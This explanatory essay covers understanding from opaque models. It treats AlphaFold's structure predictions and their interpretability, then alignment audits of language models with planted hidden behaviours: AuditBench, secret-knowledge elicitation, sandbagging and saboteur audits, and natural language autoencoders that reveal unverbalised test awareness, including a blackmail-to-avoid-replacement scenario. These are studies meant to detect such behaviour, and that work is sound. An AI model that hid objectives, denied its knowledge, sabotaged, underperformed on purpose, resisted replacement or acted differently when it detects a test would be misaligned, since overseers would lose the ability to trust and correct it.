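Biologists can test a model's predictions more directly than astronomers can, because they can make a protein and measure its shape. They have checked AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein shapes, against many measurements. AlphaFold is accurate and opaque, so it is a good test of whether people can use a model they do not understand to understand something else.

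### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape. There are twenty standard kinds of amino acid, and their order in the chain largely determines the shape. AlphaFold 2 takes this order as input, along with the sequences of related proteins and sometimes the known structures of similar ones.

The related sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. For example, position 10 may have a positive charge and position 50 a negative one in some species, with the charges reversed in others. The two positions have then evidently changed together, probably because they are neighbours in the folded protein.

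AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms, with a confidence score for each amino acid. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between atoms would match the measured ones. A distance that is wrong by 0.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) is within tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 ångströms but not 0.5, so it scores 75 out of 100. The network learned to make this estimate by training on proteins of known structure. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) write in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that a score above 70 generally means that the backbone of the chain is right, and one above 90 that the prediction very probably agrees closely with experiment.

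The main test of accuracy was CASP, a contest in which entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* attributes the wide use of structure prediction models to CASP and to the many experimental checks that followed.

Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, predict the structure of a protein together with a *ligand*, a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that on a standard test AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, and 93.2 per cent when given the pocket of the protein where the ligand binds. Masters and colleagues report a figure of about 60 per cent for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program, when it is given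 the pocket.

Those figures depend heavily on how much the test resembles the training data. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 structures released after the models' training data ended. They scored each structure's similarity to the training data by multiplying the overlap of the pockets by the overlap of the ligands' positions. All four models did much worse as similarity fell. The models usually found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand inside it. Boltz-2, a later model trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, was no better on unfamiliar cases.

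Some predictions are also physically impossible. In 23.4 per cent of them, atoms of the ligand and the protein were too close together. Adding physical constraints to one model, Boltz-1, removed most such errors but left its dependence on familiar examples unchanged. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* found that most AI methods performed worse than AutoDock Vina on unseen complexes when predictions had to be both accurate and physically valid. So in 2026 a biologist can usually rely on the predicted shape of a protein, but has much less reason to rely on the predicted position of a new drug.

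### Why an accurate prediction may explain nothing

AlphaFold outputs only a protein's finished shape. The protein reaches that shape through a series of steps, and stays in it because the forces between its atoms and the surrounding water make that shape more stable than the alternatives. A biologist can see from the output that part of a chain doubles back on itself, but not why.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that understanding is limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, rather than by the network's opacity, which many people would blame. Her first example is a model that is easy to follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. This showed how mild preferences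 could produce segregation, but nobody had evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves. Surveys later supplied some, which made the model more useful for understanding cities even though nobody had learned anything new about how it worked.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Strong. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer |
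| Which of 78 medical conditions a patient will develop, from past records | Mixed. The records partly reflect doctors' decisions about whom to test |
| Whether a person is gay, from dating-site photographs | Weak. The photographs differ in grooming and style, and research counts against a link with innate facial features |

Given five photographs each of two men, one gay and one straight, the third network could tell which was which 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the face. Sullivan replies that the network cannot support the theory without independent evidence that faces and orientation are connected in this way. The mole network is just as opaque but does help doctors understand skin cancer, so she concludes that opacity cannot be the reason one network provides understanding and the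 other does not.

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that links matter but argue that opacity matters too. Sullivan had pointed out that a climate scientist need not know which of two methods a program uses to calculate factorials, and they reply that the scientist does know what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable rule for what an image classifier computes. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people can tell which ones show a 7 only by looking at them. What is hidden in a network therefore includes what it calculates as well as how it does so.

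Räz and Beisbart also argue that the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate, and cite the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. Someone has to know which features a network uses to tell whether its success comes from real causes or from a misleading correlation. They grant that an opaque network can suggest possible causes or show scientists where to look, but deny that it can explain why something happens when nobody knows why its predictions succeed.

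The face network supports them. Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, reports that saliency maps showed the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle. This evidence about the model helped to reveal that the link was weak. Sullivan now distinguishes an *external* problem of opacity, connecting the model to the world, from an *internal* one, verifying that an account of the model's reasoning is faithful to it. She argues that people should demand more evidence on both problems when a mistake would do more harm. A theory linking faces to sexual orientation should meet a higher standard than a program that reads handwritten numbers, partly because people have used similar theories to justify discrimination.

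Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out what an explanation from a network would require. Applied to AlphaFold, his reconstruction of a network's inference would be that this protein has this sequence, AlphaFold correctly maps sequences to shapes, and so the protein has this shape. This argument may be sound, but it includes no law, cause or mechanism. The second premise might break down into smaller steps that do include them, in which case the network would contain an explanation. A biologist who knows only that AlphaFold is accurate can't tell whether it does, and so can't use or justify the explanation even if it is there. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the address.

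Beisbart considers one apparent counterexample. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the team had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks instead whether the network itself understands. He thinks it often does, if it tracks real regularities and predicts reliably, but that this understanding falls short of scientific understanding, partly because it does little to unify different phenomena. Even if AlphaFold has this kind of understanding, a biologist does not acquire it by reading AlphaFold's output.

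### Using a prediction as a clue or as evidence

A scientist may not need an explanation from the network. Like Koskinen, Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does little harm when a network only suggests an idea that people then justify in another way.

One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. They then used gradients to identify the three measurements that mattered most to its predictions. Mathematicians used these to guess a formula, found exceptions, and proved a corrected version. The proof does not depend on the network, so a mistake inside the network could not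 make the theorem false. Duede adds that the researchers could have found the three measurements without looking inside the network, by trying different combinations of inputs, although this would have taken longer.

His other case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks occur. The best theory scored 0.583, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all of the variation, including the maximum change in shear stress. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Support for the revised theory has to come from its own predictions and its agreement with physics.

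Duede gives protein folding as an example of the opposite situation, in which the network's output is itself the finding. He thinks accuracy on test data usually isn't enough to justify a scientific claim, so how the network reached its output matters. Defenders of computational reliabilism would disagree, because they think a good track record, together with other grounds, can justify believing a result that nobody can trace.

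Biologists use predicted structures in both ways. The study of Mac1 complexes describes how researchers searched for new ligands with AlphaFold 2's structures and with measured ones, then tested the candidates. The two approaches found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. A wrong prediction in such a search wastes time and materials, but researchers rely on the laboratory test to establish whether a molecule binds. If a company instead cited a predicted position as its reason for believing that a drug binds, the prediction would be the evidence. That evidence would be weak for an unfamiliar ligand, as the results of Škrinjar and colleagues show, whether or not the company could follow the calculation.

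### Pockets that should not hold a ligand

Black-box tests can also show whether a model responds to changes as a real protein would. Masters and colleagues tested this with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in the enzyme's pocket. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, and in another test changed ATP itself. They gave the altered versions to AlphaFold 3 and three other models, then used physical simulations to estimate how often the molecule would stay bound.

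| Change | Bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in or very near its measured position |
| All 11 become glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in much the same position |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two leave ATP wholly inside the pocket, and the others keep it near |
| All 11 become amino acids unlike the originals | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |
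| ATP's phosphates become groups with a total charge of +3 | 0% | Two move the molecule partly out, and two hardly move it |

Atoms overlapped in several of the predictions for the blocked pockets. CDK2 with ATP had been in the models' training data, but three of the four models also kept a ligand in place in MEK1, a protein complex that was not in that data. The researchers then altered 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 had placed the ligand correctly in 78 per cent of the unaltered complexes, and it kept the ligand in its original position in between 42 and 52 per cent of the altered ones. Users therefore could not tell from the confidence score that the pocket had gone.

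The simulations also show that binding was more plausible in some of the tests than it appears. With glycine in the pocket, ATP stays bound 42 per cent of the time, so a model that leaves it there has not clearly made a mistake. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to weaken its binding. They credit the model Chai-1 with responding as expected because it removed the sugar after the first addition. But in their simulation the sugar still stayed bound 81 per cent of the time at that stage, and the figure fell to 6 per cent only after the second addition. Judged against the simulation, the three models that barely moved the sugar after the first addition did better. The simulations are approximations too, and the researchers did not measure the binding in a laboratory.

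The blocked pockets are still strong evidence that these models do not work out a ligand's position from the forces on it, but they do not show what the models do instead. Masters and colleagues suspect that the inputs explain the result. A search for relatives of the altered CDK2 will probably return the same sequences and templates as a search for the original, so the network receives nearly the same information. The templates may matter less than they suppose, because Škrinjar and colleagues found no significant difference when they ran AlphaFold 3 on ordinary complexes without templates. The rest of the explanation could be tested without access to the model's internals by replacing the related sequences as well.

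### Charges and distances inside the network

Researchers have also looked inside these models for signs of physics. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied ESMFold, OpenFold (a copy of AlphaFold 2's design) and Boltz-1. In each model, a central stack of dozens of blocks keeps one set of activations for individual amino acids and another for all pairs of them.

The researchers took activations from a protein containing a *hairpin*, two strands that lie side by side, and put them into the network while it was processing a protein with two coils, or *helices*, in the same place. They also did the reverse. The network has one set of activations for individual amino acids and another for pairs of them. When the researchers replaced both sets in every block, the network predicted the shape from the source protein in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 attempts.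 They then repeated the successful cases one block at a time. Replacing the activations for individual amino acids worked best in about the first eight of the 48 blocks, while replacing those for pairs worked only from about block 25. The early blocks seem to pass chemical information to the pair activations, and the later ones seem to turn it into distances.

One kind of chemical information is charge, and the researchers found a direction in the activations that separates positively charged amino acids from negatively charged ones. When they shifted the activations of two neighbouring helices in opposite directions along it, as if the helices had opposite charges, all three models sometimes predicted a hairpin instead. Shifting both strands of a hairpin towards the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms further apart in ESMFold's prediction. Both results match the behaviour of real charges,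 since opposite charges attract and like charges repel.

This seems to conflict with the black-box tests, especially since both studies included Boltz-1. But a model might use charge when folding a chain and mostly ignore it when placing a ligand. It might also have learned that opposite charges often face each other across a hairpin, without representing any force. The intervention shows that the models use something that corresponds to charge, which is consistent with both explanations.

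Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, which can reveal features that nobody chose beforehand. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained them on five of ESMFold's blocks and used a language model to label 5,595 features of single amino acids and 2,972 of pairs. ESMFold starts from the activations of ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids, so the researchers tested what the later blocks add. Adding these blocks' features to a probe raised its score for detecting which amino acids touch by 0.318, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Adding shuffled features changed the score by no more than about 0.01. Properties of individual amino acids were mostly available from ESM-2 already. The later blocks therefore make the geometry much easier to read, which their training rewards.

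Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, compared features of Boltz-2 with UniProt, a database of what biologists know about proteins. In one layer, 53 per cent of the database's concepts in the test had a feature that matched them reasonably well, such as one for the active sites of certain enzymes. The figure was 20 per cent for single neurons in a version of ESM-2, though both the model and the method differ in that comparison. The researchers also used 291 of the 16,384 features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly ligands bind, rather than measured values, and accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation. Many of the most influential features responded to ligands, but the researchers had too few ligand annotations to say what those features meant.

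Automatic labelling of features is growing quickly. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of a protein model and assigned 2,984 of them to ligand-binding sites. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks such labels by turning each one into a prediction that could prove false.

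The evidence for these internal findings is computational. Lu and colleagues altered the models, Liu and colleagues checked labels against data withheld from the labelling model, and Migliorini and colleagues used an existing database. None reports a new laboratory experiment confirming a fact about proteins that was first found inside a network. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish verifying that a model has learned a known concept from discovering a new one. Finding charge, distance and active sites is verification, because biologists already knew about all three. Verification still matters, because a network without recognisable chemistry would be a poor place to look for new chemistry.

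### From the model to the protein

When AlphaFold 3 puts ATP in the altered pocket of CDK2, three things might need explaining. One is why the model gave this output. The answer might be that the related sequences in the input still indicated an ATP-binding enzyme, and changing only those sequences would test this. This question is only about the model, so access to the model is enough to answer it.

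Another question is what the model has learned in general, which Boge separates from how it learned it. For example, it may have learned that proteins in this family bind ATP at this site. A single output cannot establish that, since the model might have memorised one structure. An investigator needs results from other proteins and, as Škrinjar and colleagues showed, a record of what was in the training data. That record is outside-the-box information, which cannot be reliably recovered from the outputs or the weights.

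Biologists mostly want to know why ATP binds to real CDK2. A model could predict the binding perfectly from family resemblance, even though the resemblance is not what holds the molecule in place. The attraction between opposite charges is a much better explanation, and the evidence for it comes from chemistry and from experiments on proteins. Sullivan's link uncertainty applies here, and knowing the network in more detail cannot remove it.

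The same is true of the hairpins. ESMFold computes chemistry in its earlier blocks and distances in its later ones, but a real chain need not settle them in that order. A biologist could test whether charge matters to a particular hairpin as it does in the model by replacing a positive amino acid on one strand with a negative one, making the protein, and measuring whether the hairpin still forms. Lu and colleagues' work suggests which amino acids to change. If the real hairpin still forms after a change that removes it from the prediction, their account could still be correct for the model, but it would be wrong for the protein.

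## Language models with planted behaviours: audits with and without internals

Researchers can't directly measure a language model's hidden aims, so to test how much access to internals helps an audit, they train an unusual behaviour into a model themselves. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Investigators who have not been told what the behaviour is then try to find it. Some can only talk to the model, while others can also read or alter its activations. The planted behaviour is the ground truth for checking their answers, and the difference in success between the two groups measures the value of the extra access.

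Grading investigators against experts' explanations works less well. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a component that experts had described as attending to the previous word. They found that it attended most strongly to that word in only 42 per cent of 150 passages. The AI system they were testing also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published answers.

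### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first such game in 2025. Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human raters and makes systematic mistakes. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not users would like the result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders were among the tools that led teams to the answer.

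Four teams are too few to show what each tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again. AI agents can start afresh any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13 per cent of its games, and its tendency to fix on an early hypothesis held it back. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic also used this game to develop it.

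Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning, but they require different kinds of access. A sparse autoencoder needs the model's activations, while a search of the training data needs only outside-the-box information, not the model's weights. The search may also have been unusually easy here because the behaviour was planted with documents that describe it, an idea Sheshadri and colleagues took from this game. Anyone who can search such documents may find the answer written out. The agents' wins therefore do not show how well an investigator would do with internals alone.

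### Fifty-six models

AuditBench gives a cleaner comparison because its investigator never sees the training data. It has 14 behaviours, including flattery, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off fake solutions to impossible programming problems as real ones. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 56 models. They used either documents describing the behaviour or conversations showing it, then trained the models, some more strongly than others, not to admit it.

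The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
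| Unusual ways of sampling text from the model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The tool that reached 58.0 per cent has the model continue plain text instead of answering in a chat. It succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. The four groups are equal in size, so its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31 per cent. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour will probably produce more of them when it continues a text, so much of this tool's lead may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours.

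Four of the five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (adding a pattern to the activations to push the answers in some direction) and the *logit lens*, which translates a half-finished computation into words. The fifth was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' average effect depended on the target.

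| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Access to internals could make a large difference in single cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone mentioned specific legislation. One version of it was trained on documents and then trained less strongly against admitting the behaviour. The agent exposed the behaviour in that version in 1 of 16 audits when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it could use features for AI governance and regulation to choose its questions. An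 activation oracle raised the number to 14, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour. With a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found it in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies.

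### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and they found several causes.

Agents often failed to use effective tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. This explains why the same sampling methods were useless when the agent used them alone but very effective when a helper model supplied the prompts.

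Other tools distracted the agent from work it would have done well without them. With chat alone, it identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but in only 37 when it could also read the automated tester's summaries. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries did help with a model that deferred to users even when they were wrong, raising the number of successful audits from 17 to 41. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often reported faults they did not have.

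The agent also had to turn evidence into a hypothesis. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew the answer would recognise the clue at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Agents could misread black-box evidence too. When summaries of another model plainly described enthusiasm that grew over a conversation, agents took it for flattery.

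AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool works with a particular investigator, and a more capable investigator might learn more from noisy readings of activations. Its scoring is also lenient, because nine wrong guesses are not penalised if the tenth is right, though a company that received ten suspicions about its model would have to work out which to believe.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

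In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made auditing tools easier to compare by giving the investigator little freedom. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One model gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction, and a third answers as if the user were a particular gender. The investigator, a small language model, read one exchange and whatever a tool had extracted, then guessed the secret.

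In ordinary conversations, white-box tools usually improved the guesses. When the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secret, the guesses did not improve, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore mostly detecting something the training had added.

When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best black-box methods did better. Methods in which the auditor starts a line of the conversation and the model finishes it revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time, but nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word. White-box tools helped less because a model can refuse a question without calling up the answer, and its activations for that question may then not contain the secret. This problem applies to any method that reads activations.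 Even an auditor with access to every weight has to find an input that makes the model use what it knows.

"Black-box" access here includes writing the start of the model's reply and prompting it without the chat format, which many services do not allow. Some of the results credited to black-box tools in these studies therefore depend on permissions that an outside evaluator would have to request, although these are much easier to grant than access to the weights.

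Neither black-box nor white-box access guarantees a successful audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that investigators in an auditing game could not reliably tell models that deliberately underperform on tests from harmless ones.

### Traces of the planting

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces that ordinary training does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran random web text through 33 models with planted behaviours and through the original models they were trained from. For the first few words of each text, they subtracted the original model's activations from the planted model's and averaged the differences. They then translated the result into words and used it to steer the model's answers. For a model trained on false facts about baking,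 the words included "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking.

An agent with this information and five exchanges identified at least the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without it managed 39 per cent with 50 exchanges. Minder and colleagues treat this advantage as a warning. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes makes every document easier to predict, so the model learns the push and applies it everywhere. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training removed most of the trace, and the agents' average scores then fell below the score given for identifying the general subject. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, when they had not mixed in unrelated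 conversations and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

A planted behaviour may also be easier to read because it is stronger. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this with 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training until nearly all the models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habits still varied widely in how easily they could be read from the models' internals. An activation oracle named the habit 41 per cent of the time on average, but only about 11 per cent when the researchers had worked it into a stage of the model's general training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a habit. The figure was 16 per cent for models that had learned the habit by imitating another planted model. Adding unrelated data had no consistent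 effect. In eight comparisons, it made the habit harder for the oracle to name in two, easier in two and barely changed the result in four.

These results suggest that models with planted behaviours make white-box tools look too good. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace checked what else the training had done to such models, and found that a damaged model can also make a good tool look bad. Two of the models trained on false baking facts showed the planted behaviour equally often, but one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens.

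Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, so that it favoured one diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for the young and low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 versions. All three white-box tools helped it find the bias about race, but steering made it worse at finding the one about age. Agents with only black-box access did far better on versions that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Better-preserved models revealed more of the bias about race but less of the one about gender, so no simple correction would let us use results from planted models to predict results for real ones. These are correlations, and the study does not show that damage to a model causes the differences.

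Models don't always show the behaviours planted in them, so the ground truth for an audit can be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base, Qwen3-14B. It required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model shows little of the planted behaviour.

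Sheshadri and colleagues also discovered a flaw in AuditBench's models that they had not planted. An error in the training data had taught some of the models to continue past the end of their answers and invent the user's next message. In the worst case, this affected 66.3 per cent of responses to a set of test prompts. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rate for chat alone, first reported as about 37 per cent, changed little. But a tool that had reacted to the invented messages would have been detecting the training error rather than a planted behaviour.

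### From planted behaviours to real models

For Anthropic's *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company without training them to hide it. A person working with an automated agent caught all three and accused neither of two harmless models. The researchers infer that Anthropic's audit would notice if current Claude models were openly trying to sabotage the company.

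The word "openly" properly limits the claim, but three successes are weak evidence even for open saboteurs. An audit that catches 37 per cent of them would catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the result rules out only detection rates below about 37 per cent. Applying the result to real saboteurs also assumes that they would resemble the planted ones.

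A similar assumption weakens the case that evaluators can do without internals. The best black-box tools won in AuditBench, but AuditBench had confirmed that every model showed its behaviour in conversations designed to bring it out, so the right prompts existed in every case. A behaviour with a trigger so rare that an auditor is unlikely to guess it would be much harder for black-box tools to find, and reading the internals might help most there. Tests on behaviour that nobody planted avoid some of these problems, but they lack a known answer to check against.

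In early 2026, outside evaluators still usually had only black-box access, so they could seldom choose between the two approaches. Charnock and colleagues add that companies gave these evaluators limited information about their models, which was often impossible to verify. Anthropic's own auditors, by contrast, had used agents that could apply interpretability tools and search training data to help examine Claude Opus 4 before its release.

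The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they think match the code's wording.

| Standard in the code | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
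| "The state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A large gain in capability |
| "More innovative" processes | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

Companies have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access, because even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a staff member who handles evaluators' requests, would address most of these concerns. At the lowest of their access levels, an evaluator might have little more than the ordinary chat used in AuditBench, with which Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the planted behaviour in almost two-thirds of audits. A skilled human team would probably do better, but it would be searching without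 confirmation that there was anything to find.

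## Activations turned into text: what a language model does not say

An auditor who does not know whether there is anything to find has no obvious question to ask about a model's activations. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that works without one. It takes the activation at one point in a text, a list of thousands of numbers, and writes a short description of what those numbers contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain how it works and how they used it to audit Claude models before release in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

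### From numbers to words and back

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average of

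‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its output moves closer to h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes descriptions, and training makes the kind that led to small rebuilding errors more likely.

The researchers measure success as the share of variation recovered, 1 − (average error ÷ V), where V is the average error from always guessing the mean activation. A share of 0 means doing no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect recovery. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

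Suppose the two-neuron network's final activations are (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4) equally often. The mean is (1.5, 1.5), and V is 5.5. If the verbaliser writes only "first number larger" or "second number larger", the reconstructor's best answers are (3, 0) and (0, 3) respectively. The squared error is then always 1, so the share recovered is 1 − 1/5.5, or about 0.82. The score would be the same if the verbaliser wrote "cat" and "dog", once the reconstructor had learned the code. Writing "second number larger, in red ink" would not lower the score either, because the reconstructor can ignore the extra words. Training therefore rewards descriptions that make rebuilding possible, whether or not they are true.

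To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be representing internally at a given point in a text. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the share recovered rose. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The share recovered fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, which is evidence against the "cat" and "dog" possibility but not against the red ink one.

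Rebuilding activations more accurately does not always make the descriptions more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such tools for 500 rounds. After the first 100, rebuilding kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when an author had written a book or how the model had solved a maths problem. Such information may be valuable to an auditor but contribute little to rebuilding the activation.

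### Tests that a model recognises without saying so

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and auditors usually look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a text description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

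To measure how common this is, the researchers took activations from 50 random points in each of the model's responses. They flagged a transcript if another model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The paper and the company's summary, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), give these rates for Opus 4.6:

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
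| A test of destructive actions during coding | 16%, though the model never mentioned a test |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50, both conversations about designing tests) |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

Nobody can directly observe how the model interpreted the situation, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for instance turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The share flagged fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also steered the model with a pattern of activations taken from prompts in which a test is announced. In all six tests where they tried this, adding the pattern raised the share flagged and subtracting it lowered the share.

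The rewritten prompts are weak evidence that the verbaliser reads anything beyond the text, because a person who saw only the prompts would also find the exam question more like a test. Steering is better evidence, but it mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect the pattern when researchers add it to the activations.

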